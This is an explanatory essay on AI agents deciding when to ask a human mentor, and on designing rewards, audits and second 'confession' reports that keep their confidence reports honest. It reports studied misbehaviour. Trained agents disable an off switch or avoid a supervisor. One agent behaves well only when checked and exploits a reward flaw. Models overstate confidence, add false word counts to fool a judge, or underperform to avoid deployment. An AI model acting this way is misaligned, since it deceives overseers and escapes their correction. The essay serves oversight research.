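The agent starts with a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from the agent's actions. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level, β. It values each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of the selected models and prefers the plan with the highest such value. Cohen and Hutter call the result the pessimistic value.

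Suppose the agent has three world-models with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under them, and a familiar plan is worth 0.5 under all three. The new plan has the higher average value, 0.79. But if β is 0.95, the agent has to consider all three models, so it values the new plan at 0.1, the lowest of the three values, and chooses the familiar one.

To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor's behavior, using the probabilities it assigns to each. It then calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor takes over if those earnings exceed the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero. If the mentor would earn 0.7 and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent in the example asks 10% of the time.

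### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. It covers any event that a program can recognize within the limits on time and memory that define the agent's world-models. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause such an event is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

Here w is the prior probability of a particular world-model, which matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can favor the true model over this one. While the agent considers this model, any action that would cause the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or, if every plan has a pessimistic value of zero, lets the mentor decide, without having to be told which events are bad.

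This guarantee requires a β very close to 1. If w is one in a million, a 99% assurance requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period can raise w, because the agent then starts with better-informed beliefs. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen says that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

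Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the agent's chance of asking falls to zero. They don't prove how quickly either happens. They assume that the agent's sets of models include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, and that its rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The calculations are intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

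A pessimistic agent can still act differently from its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. At any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

### What a penalty could change

This agent's reward doesn't depend on how often it asks. But if a developer trained a similar agent with a penalty for queries, training could reduce queries by changing how cautious the agent is. The table extends the example, assuming that the mentor would always earn 0.7.

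| What changed | Plan chosen | Pessimistic value | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Familiar | 0.5 | 10% |
| Observations ruled out the third model | New | 0.8 | 0% |
| The penalty lowered β to 0.8 | New | 0.8 | 0% |
| The penalty doubled the range of the random amount | Familiar | 0.5 | 5% |

Ruling out the third model and lowering β lead to the same behavior. In the first case, the agent has learned that the new plan is safe. In the second, it has stopped considering a world in which the plan goes badly, although it still gives that world a 10% probability.

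A penalty that affects only the comparison with the mentor is less dangerous. The theorem on unprecedented events still holds, provided the mentor takes over whenever the pessimistic value is zero. But the agent may perform worse. For example, if the penalty requires the mentor to be better by at least 0.2, an agent sure of earning 0.5 will never ask a mentor who could earn 0.6. A developer who wants fewer queries should therefore keep β fixed and adjust the comparison.

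### Handing over at random times

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design that produces similar caution. The agent maximizes its average expected reward over all its world-models instead of planning for the worst of them. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts by believing that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new.

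A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this. A mentor also takes over for blocks of steps at random times, so that the agent can discover good strategies it would not have tried. A random block starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3). Random queries can also help keep an agent's reports honest.

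Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen prove how quickly their agent catches up with its mentors. It does about as well as the best of them on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The share of steps under a mentor's control also falls to zero, but it can fall very slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward count 1% less for each step of delay, their formulas imply that random blocks take up about 70% of steps near the millionth and 4% near the trillionth.

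The safety theorem applies to any event that a program can recognize. If the shortest such program is K bits long and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Each additional bit therefore doubles the L that the guarantee requires. It also doubles the upper bound on the expected number of handovers for safety, which is proportional to L, so protection against more complicated events may take more of a mentor's time.

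Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run this agent exactly. The agent also avoids harmless novelty, including good results that its mentors could never achieve, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

### Why a fixed budget runs out

Both designs let the query rate fall to zero, but this isn't safe in every environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces T situations in turn and either acts or asks a mentor in each. Its payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding it throughout.

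They prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the agent becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even if the mentor never would. This holds even if the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones, an assumption they call local generalization.

Their proof arranges the situations on a line and divides the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section. The safe action varies independently across sections, so an agent that queries in one section learns nothing about the others. An agent with too few queries has to guess in many sections.

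Suppose there are 20,000 sections and the agent can ask 10,000 questions. It learns the safe action in half the sections and guesses in the rest. If risk changes with distance as steeply as the proof allows, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 80,000 per round. The agent then has about a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100,000 rounds, less than 5% over a million, and almost no chance over ten million. In environments like this, the question budget has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds to keep the agent equally safe.

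The agent can do better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. Formally, the class has either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with situations that aren't too concentrated in a few places. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions the class can reproduce. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for such classes that asks the mentor at random times and whenever a situation is too different from those in which the mentor has chosen the action the agent is considering. As T grows, the share of rounds with a query and the extra risk compared with the mentor both fall to zero.

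This share may also fall slowly. The proven bound on it shrinks as T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million rounds is 10% if n is 1 and 72% if n is 10.

These results don't contradict Cohen and Hutter's theorem that queries fall to zero. Their theorem describes what happens over time in a fixed world, while the worst case in the other proof gets more complicated as the number of rounds increases.

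A developer can't choose a safe query budget based only on how much human time queries take, because the number of queries an agent needs depends on how much of its environment is still unfamiliar and how well its knowledge carries over to new situations. Penalizing queries is especially risky if catastrophes are too rare to occur in training, because the agent then loses reward for every query but almost never experiences a catastrophe that a query would have prevented.

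### When the answer binds the agent

In many deployments, the agent asks for permission and has to obey the answer. Suppose an agent values plan A at 1 and a fallback at 0.2, and the human permits A with probability 0.6. Asking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 to the agent, and acting without asking is worth 1. The agent therefore avoids asking, even though asking carries no penalty. Uncertainty about the human's view does not change this, because asking is worth less than 1 unless permission is certain. With a 99% chance of permission, for example, asking is worth 0.992.

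The risk of refusal affects this agent like a query penalty of 0.32. If low stated confidence triggers the request for permission, the agent has a reason to overstate its confidence even when the developer sets no penalty. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, with an accuracy score of weight 1, an overseer who wants to approve agents with at least a 0.4 chance of success would have to require a stated confidence of about 0.97.

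*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how an agent can instead gain from an answer that binds it. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. If the human decides at random, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options, as in the example above. But if the robot wants whatever the human wants and is unsure what that is, waiting can be better, because the human's decision carries information about whether the action is good.

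We can change the example to fit this case while keeping the agent's average estimate of plan A and the chance of permission the same. Suppose A is worth 1.8 to the human with probability 0.6 and −0.2 with probability 0.4, for an average of 1. The human knows which is true and permits A only if it is better than the fallback. Asking is now worth 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.16, so the agent gains 0.16 by asking and would accept a query penalty of up to that amount.

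Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human. The robot strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either better or worse than switching off. The gain disappears as the robot becomes certain about the action's value, so training that inflates an agent's certainty would remove its reason to ask.

The human also has to be reliable enough. In the example, if the human is equally likely to make the right decision in both cases, asking is worthwhile only when that probability is above about 86%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

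*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with information the human lacks sometimes serves even a perfectly rational human best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected payoff, but limited communication can make the agent defer less often. An agent that shares the human's goals therefore doesn't always have a reason to ask.

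### Learning to avoid being overridden

An agent that would get more reward by avoiding a human's veto won't necessarily learn to avoid it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. The paper studies agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another, for example because a supervisor intervenes.

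Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards, even if a supervisor would block that next action. In the first permission example, it would value reaching the decision about plan A at 1. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action instead of the best one. Langlois and Everitt distinguish Empirical Sarsa, which uses the action actually carried out, from Virtual Sarsa, which uses the action the agent's policy would have chosen. Empirical Sarsa would value reaching the decision at 0.68, because 40% of the time the agent gets the fallback instead of plan A. It would therefore learn to avoid the supervisor by taking a detour worth 0.9, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would not.

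They tested these three algorithms and an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward. In one test, the agent could disable an off switch. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. In the third, it chose between doing a task in reality and doing it in a less rewarding simulation, and it could exploit a flaw in the reward in either. If it chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and stopped the agent if it exploited the flaw there.

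| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky | Behavior in the third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and was stopped |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and was stopped |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chose the simulation, where there was no supervisor |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chose reality, passed the check and exploited the flaw |

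The evolution strategy earned the most in the third test by learning to behave well only in the simulation. All 100 training runs gave the same results there. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite earning less, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong. But because these algorithms don't account for overrides, they also ignore damage an agent does to itself, as the whisky test shows.

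GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, rewards whole responses, so it is probably closer to the evolution strategy than to Q-learning, although Langlois and Everitt didn't test it. A language-model agent that sometimes loses reward when a human refuses permission could therefore learn to avoid asking, even if asking carries no penalty. The agents designed by Cohen and Hutter and by Ebtekar and Cohen are more like Q-learning, because they choose their plans as if no mentor would ever take over.

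### A coin the agent didn't notice

An agent that has good reason to ask for help may still not notice that it should. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent ignored it and kept running right.

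The researchers then let the agent ask an expert for help. The expert was a second agent trained on the new levels, and asking it carried no penalty. They compared methods of deciding when to ask, with every method asking at the same rate, and ran each one on 1,000 levels.

In the first group of methods, the agent asked when the probabilities it assigned to its possible moves showed uncertainty. This worked better than never asking, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better. The researchers suspect this was because more questions came early enough to prevent the mistake. A program that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal activations did only about as well as asking at random.

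To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask. The program given the game screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal activations asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It seemed to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, even when there was no coin. Both programs got the coin more often than any of the earlier methods.

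The researchers say this suggests that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because the second program might have relied on ledges even if the activations contained some information about the coin. A probe trained to locate the coin from those activations would be a better test.

If the coin was missing from the internal state, the caution described earlier wouldn't have helped. With the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, an agent asks its mentor for help when a situation is unfamiliar, but levels that differed only in the coin's position would have produced the same activations. A pessimistic agent would have needed world-models that included the coin. It could then have kept both explanations of its training rewards, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, and satisfied both by collecting the coin on its way to the wall.

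Rewarding honest reports wouldn't have helped either. The agent rarely showed uncertainty when it came to the coin, so an honest report there would usually have been confident. Scoring its confidence on the new levels could have taught it to state less confidence in general, or near ledges. But unless that training also changed what the agent represented, no incentive for honesty could have made it ask about the coin.

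## Payments, random queries and audits that keep the report honest

The CoinRun agent rarely had any doubt to report when it ran past the coin. An agent that has a useful estimate of its chances may still misreport it if reporting low confidence triggers a query that lowers its reward. A developer can try to remove that incentive, score reports through random checks, penalize false reports, or ask for a second report that has no effect on what the agent is allowed to do.

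### Charging the agent for acting alone

In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, an agent with a true chance p of success reports r. It loses β(r − p)² in accuracy and gains γ if the overseer lets it act alone, which happens with probability q(r). Suppose the developer also charges the agent γ whenever it acts alone. Its expected reward is then

−β(r − p)² + γq(r) − γq(r) = −β(r − p)²,

which is highest when r = p. If the gain from acting alone comes from a query penalty of 0.09, the developer subtracts 0.09 when the agent acts alone too, so the agent loses 0.09 whatever it reports.

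Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.09, and the overseer should consult a human when the chance of success is below 0.4. Without the charge, an agent with a true chance of 0.3 can claim 0.4, lose 0.01 for inaccuracy and gain 0.09 by acting alone. With the charge, the same claim loses it 0.01 and gains it nothing. The overseer can then keep the threshold at 0.4 instead of raising it to 0.7, and anyone who reads the log can read a reported 0.5 as a 0.5 chance of success.

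Boutilier proposed this remedy for human experts. His compensation rule pays the weather forecaster a proper score and subtracts whatever she gains from the mayor's decision. He proves that no other form of payment rule makes honesty always the best policy. Lovén and Tarkoma prove a matching theorem for an agent that seeks approval, whose payment must be a proper score minus exactly γ times the probability of approval. The theorem puts no restriction on the approval rule, so the overseer can choose any threshold without giving the agent a reason to lie.

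The threshold alone then determines how many reports lead to a query. If all chances from 0 to 1 are equally common, a threshold of 0.4 sends 40% of cases to a human and a threshold of 0.3 sends 30%. A developer who wants fewer queries lowers the threshold, and the agent can't reduce them further by overstating its confidence.

Avoiding a query no longer increases the agent's reward, so the accuracy score has to reward the agent for becoming more competent. The Brier score alone doesn't, since an honest agent has the same expected loss with a 10% chance of success as with a 90% chance. The RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues does, because it adds a point for a right answer.

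If a raised bar would already separate the cases perfectly, the charge only makes the reports truthful and doesn't improve the overseer's decisions. When the gain from acting alone is too large for any bar to work (above 0.36 in this example), the charge also improves the decisions.

### When the developer doesn't know the agent's stake

The developer has to know γ to cancel it, and the query penalty may be only part of γ. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task, training discounts rewards by 1% per step, and a human takes ten steps to answer. Waiting lowers the reward's value to about 0.90, so the agent loses almost 0.10 by asking even if the developer sets no query penalty. A limit on the number of steps could have a similar effect. A helpful answer counteracts these losses by raising the agent's chance of earning the task reward.

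A charge that is slightly off still removes most of the harm. If the true stake is 0.09 and the developer charges 0.08, the agent gains 0.01 by acting alone. With the bar at 0.4, agents whose true chance is between 0.3 and 0.4 will then claim 0.4. If all chances are equally common and an error counts as a loss of 1, the overseer loses an average of 0.005 per case compared with perfect decisions, down from 0.045 with no charge. A charge of 0.10 causes the same loss, but because agents with chances between 0.4 and 0.5 understate their confidence to get a query.

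Boutilier's general bound is that the agent can gain at most 2δ by misreporting if the developer knows its stake in each decision to within a range of width δ. The bound falls to δ if the developer uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint. The incentive to misreport is greatest near the threshold, where a wrong decision does the least harm.

A developer could use the reports to help set the charge. Reports will bunch at the bar if the charge is too low and just below the bar if it is too high, so the developer could adjust the charge until neither happens.

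In the ten-task example, the surcharge on queries means an agent that is 60% sure of a harder task loses 2 if it says so, but has an expected loss of only 1.6 if it claims to be 75% sure. If the developer also applies the surcharge when the agent acts alone, the expected loss from the false claim rises to 2.6, so the agent does better by reporting 60%.

Cancelling the surcharge is enough here because the agent's remaining losses match the overseer's. If the developer then lowers the threshold to 0.5 because people are busy, the agent would rather ask about the harder tasks than risk an error. It can get a query by claiming to be less than 50% sure, which saves it 0.6 per task. To prevent this, the developer has to also cancel the agent's losses from errors and rely on the accuracy score to reward competence.

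Lovén and Tarkoma leave the charge out of their main model because the overseer may be unable to impose it. Someone else may have set the score, as with a public benchmark or a reward model that has already been trained. The agent may also gain from approval in a way that nobody can deduct.

An expert may also refuse to make a forecast. If the forecaster expects the mayor to book the banquet hall anyway, she keeps her full benefit by staying silent. Boutilier shows that, to prevent this, the payment scheme must leave her at least as well off as her preferred decision would. A developer can instead penalize an AI agent for staying silent. Under the Brier score, an honest report has an expected loss of at most 0.25, so an agent that leaves out its confidence should lose at least that much and trigger a query.

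### Scoring predictions that nobody tested

The charge makes an agent honest only if the developer can score all its reports, including those that send a case to a human. If nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded on those cases, the reports get no score, and the agent has a reason to misreport even without a query penalty.

Whether an agent overstates or understates its confidence depends on how it is scored. Under the RLCR reward, an agent with a 0.3 chance of success expects to earn 0.08 if it claims 0.4 and acts, but nothing if it honestly reports 0.3 and a human takes over, so it overstates its confidence. Under a plain Brier penalty, even an agent with a 0.9 chance of success loses 0.09 on average by acting and nothing by asking, so it understates its confidence to avoid being scored.

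*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which experts have no stake in the decision itself. A company wants to invest in whichever of solar or wind energy is more likely to be profitable. It pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, but it can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

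If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. Chen and colleagues credit the idea behind this example to Othman and Sandholm, who had shown that such markets don't reward accuracy properly.

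The company can solve this by choosing at random, giving every option some chance, and dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. If it chooses solar with probability 0.05, it multiplies the score for the solar forecast by 20. The expected score for that forecast is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 times its ordinary value. The expert can no longer gain by steering the company towards an option, because a less likely option has a proportionally larger multiplier. Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty require every option to have some chance, so the company can't always choose the option that the forecasts favor.

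For an AI agent, only the options that reveal whether it was right need some chance of being chosen, because it makes a single prediction about its own success. What this requires depends on how people discover errors:

- If only acting reveals the result, the overseer must sometimes let the agent act despite a low report. Doing so in 5% of the cases below a bar of 0.4 costs the overseer 0.004 per case on average, under the same assumptions as before. That is a small loss, but these are the cases most likely to fail, so the method is unsuitable when one failure could be disastrous.
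- If errors go unnoticed until a human looks, the overseer must sometimes consult a human despite a high report. These random queries take up human time but carry no extra risk.

### What a 5% query rate does to the score

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in each answer, and a human checks a random 5% of its answers. The Brier penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Unchecked answers get no penalty, so the penalties for checked answers are multiplied by 20 to compensate, making them 0.2 and 16.2. The average penalty is still 0.09 per answer, but its standard deviation rises from 0.24 to 1.14, which makes the variance about 23 times as large.

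Random queries slow down learning. If the agent claims 95% instead of 90%, its average penalty rises by only 0.0025. If a human checks every answer, this difference reaches two standard errors after 576 answers. At a 5% query rate, it takes about 11,600 answers, roughly 20 times as many, though the human still checks only about 580 of them.

The large penalties also create a practical risk, because developers sometimes limit extreme rewards, as Li and colleagues did with their reward for information gain. Such a limit can make a false claim of certainty score better than an honest report. If a developer caps the weighted penalty at 5, the honest agent loses 0.68 on average per checked answer. An agent that claims certainty loses nothing when it is right and 5 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.50.

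Random queries supply the missing outcomes, but an agent still gains by avoiding a query. Suppose β is 1 again and the agent gains 0.09 by acting alone. With random queries in 5% of cases above the bar, a report of 0.4 still lets it act alone 95% of the time. Agents with a true chance above about 0.11 will claim 0.4, compared with 0.10 without random queries. So the developer still needs the charge for acting alone or a higher bar.

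If every case had a 5% chance of a query regardless of the report, the stake would disappear, but the reports would no longer direct human attention to the doubtful cases.

Chen and colleagues also show how to avoid randomizing. The decision maker asks one expert to recommend an option and pays according to the result. For an AI agent, the developer could subtract 4 for an error and 1 for a query and let the agent choose between acting and asking. If those penalties match the actual harm from errors and queries, an agent that judges its chances accurately will correctly ask when its chance of being right is below 0.75. But the developer learns the agent's choice, not its confidence. The method also assumes that the agent has no other stake in the choice, so an extra penalty for queries would distort the recommendation just as it distorts a report of confidence.

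### How large a penalty an audit needs

An audit checks whether the agent reported what it believed. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyzes audits of experts whose predictions can influence the outcome. For example, a forecast of high inflation can cause inflation by leading people to buy goods early. In one version, an expert who believes the probability is p and reports r moves the true probability to αr + (1 − α)p. If α is 0.5, the probability moves halfway from p to r. An extreme forecast then makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the expert's score.

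In Chan's model, the probability of failing an audit grows with the distance between report and belief, and a failure carries a penalty c. Chan proves that under a strictly proper score, no value of c makes truthful reporting exactly optimal unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. The audit rarely catches a misreport that is close to the truth, so a small exaggeration gains more than it loses.

A larger penalty c shrinks the exaggeration. If the score is quadratic, α is 0.5 and the chance of failing the audit is (r − p)², an expert who believes 0.7 reports 0.7 + 0.1/c, which is 0.80 when c is 1 and 0.71 when c is 10.

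Chan finds that a fixed payment works better than a proper score here. With fixed pay, the expert gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. The audit is then the only part of the reward that depends on the report, so any positive penalty makes honesty optimal.

Chan's experts have no stake in a decision, but the same audit can be added to Lovén and Tarkoma's model. The expected penalty is c(r − p)², which has the same effect as raising the weight on accuracy from β to β + c. This lowers the largest exaggeration that still benefits the agent to √(γ/(β + c)). The table uses β = 1 and γ = 0.09, and its last column shows the penalty needed if the overseer audits only 5% of reports.

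| Audit penalty c, all reports audited | Largest exaggeration | Penalty needed if 5% are audited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 60 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 160 |
| 35 | 0.05 | 700 |
| 899 | 0.01 | 17,980 |

Halving the exaggeration requires about four times the combined weight on accuracy. A modest audit can therefore prevent large exaggerations, but preventing small ones takes penalties far larger than the 1 point an agent might earn for a right answer. Fixed pay doesn't help, because it removes the accuracy score but not the agent's gain from acting alone, which leaves only the audit to discourage exaggeration.

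A penalty proportional to the size of the misreport could make honesty exactly optimal. Lovén and Tarkoma note that a score with a sharp corner at the truth can avoid their impossibility result. Suppose the expected penalty is c times the distance between r and p, and the approval probability rises linearly from 0 at 0.325 to 1 at 0.475. Overstating confidence by 0.01 then gains the agent at most 0.006, so a c of 0.6 is enough to offset the gain. Because approval rises gradually, the overseer makes a few wrong decisions near 0.4, but the resulting loss is only about 0.001 per case.

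### What the auditor has to know

All of these calculations assume that an auditor can tell how far a report is from the agent's belief. Chan acknowledges that this requires knowing p, and that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. An auditor could subpoena a bank's documents to see what its analysts believed, but an AI agent may leave no comparable record.

If the agent can repeat a task safely, the auditor could have it make 100 attempts and compare its report with the share that succeed. For an agent with a 0.5 chance, this share has a standard error of 0.05, so the auditor can't reliably tell an honest 0.5 from an exaggerated 0.55. But a squared penalty still works on average. If m is the measured share, the expected value of (r − m)² is

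(r − p)² + variance of m.

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the agent still does best by reporting p. With a single attempt, this is the Brier score. Repeated attempts reduce the noise but don't add a new kind of incentive. They also smooth out the sharp corner that a proportional penalty depends on, so such a penalty may no longer make honesty exactly optimal.

A systematic error in the measurement is more serious. If a probe of the agent's activations reads 0.1 too high, the squared penalty trains the agent to overstate its confidence by 0.1. Training against the probe could also change the activations in ways that stop the probe from working.

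Another drawback of comparing reports with success rates is that it penalizes honest mistakes as well as lies. That may be useful in training, where the developer wants the agent to judge its chances better. But a failed audit of this kind doesn't show that the agent said something it didn't believe.

Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithmic system. During training, a developer can subtract the penalty from the reward. After training, a failed audit changes the agent's behavior only if the developer retrains the agent or restricts what it may do.

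### A second report with its own reward

OpenAI has trained models to write a second output, called a confession, after completing a task. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did it, and any uncertainties or conflicts. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and that the confession doesn't affect the reward for the task. A model that cheated can therefore keep its task reward and get more by admitting that it cheated.

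A language model judges the confession, and a model in training might learn to fool this judge too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. In its confession, it might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge by denying that it cheated. But if it can point to the exact place where it cheated, the judge will probably accept its admission more than half the time, so it gets more reward by confessing.

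One test used a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the model learned to add false word counts, such as "(12)", to sentences of a different length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%, even though the same weak model judged them.

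In follow-up tests on types of misbehavior outside the training data, a newer version of the training made models more likely to admit that misbehavior had caused them to fail an objective. Training made little difference when they hadn't misbehaved. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to answer badly because scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it was trying to stay under the limit.

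Barak and colleagues report no test of numerical confidence or of queries, but the design could extend to both. An agent would report one number before acting, which decides whether the overseer consults a human, and a second number afterwards, which affects only a separate accuracy reward. An agent with a 0.5 chance of success might claim 0.7 to avoid the consultation and then report 0.5 afterwards. The developer could see the exaggeration in each case instead of inferring it from dozens of outcomes.

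Lovén and Tarkoma call this domain separation. They note that it fully restores honesty, but only in a report that the overseer doesn't use to decide on approval. The separation is also easy to break. If the developer subtracts 0.09 whenever the second number shows an exaggeration, the agent in this example does better to repeat 0.7, which loses it only 0.04 in accuracy. The developer can safely use the second numbers to study how much agents exaggerate, and perhaps to set the bar for the next training run, but not to penalize an agent for admitting that it exaggerated.

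Scoring the second number also requires outcomes, so the developer may still need random queries. OpenAI's confession judge doesn't need the right answers, so a developer can add confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning. A judge that reads only the transcript can check an admission of cheating against the evidence, but it often can't tell whether an agent was 50% or 70% sure.

A confession also comes too late to prevent a mistake. Barak and colleagues describe the method as a way to report misbehavior after the fact. They also found that models are more likely to fail to confess when they are confused than when they break a rule on purpose. A second report may therefore reveal an exaggeration that the agent knows about, but an agent whose internal estimate is too high would probably give the same wrong number twice.
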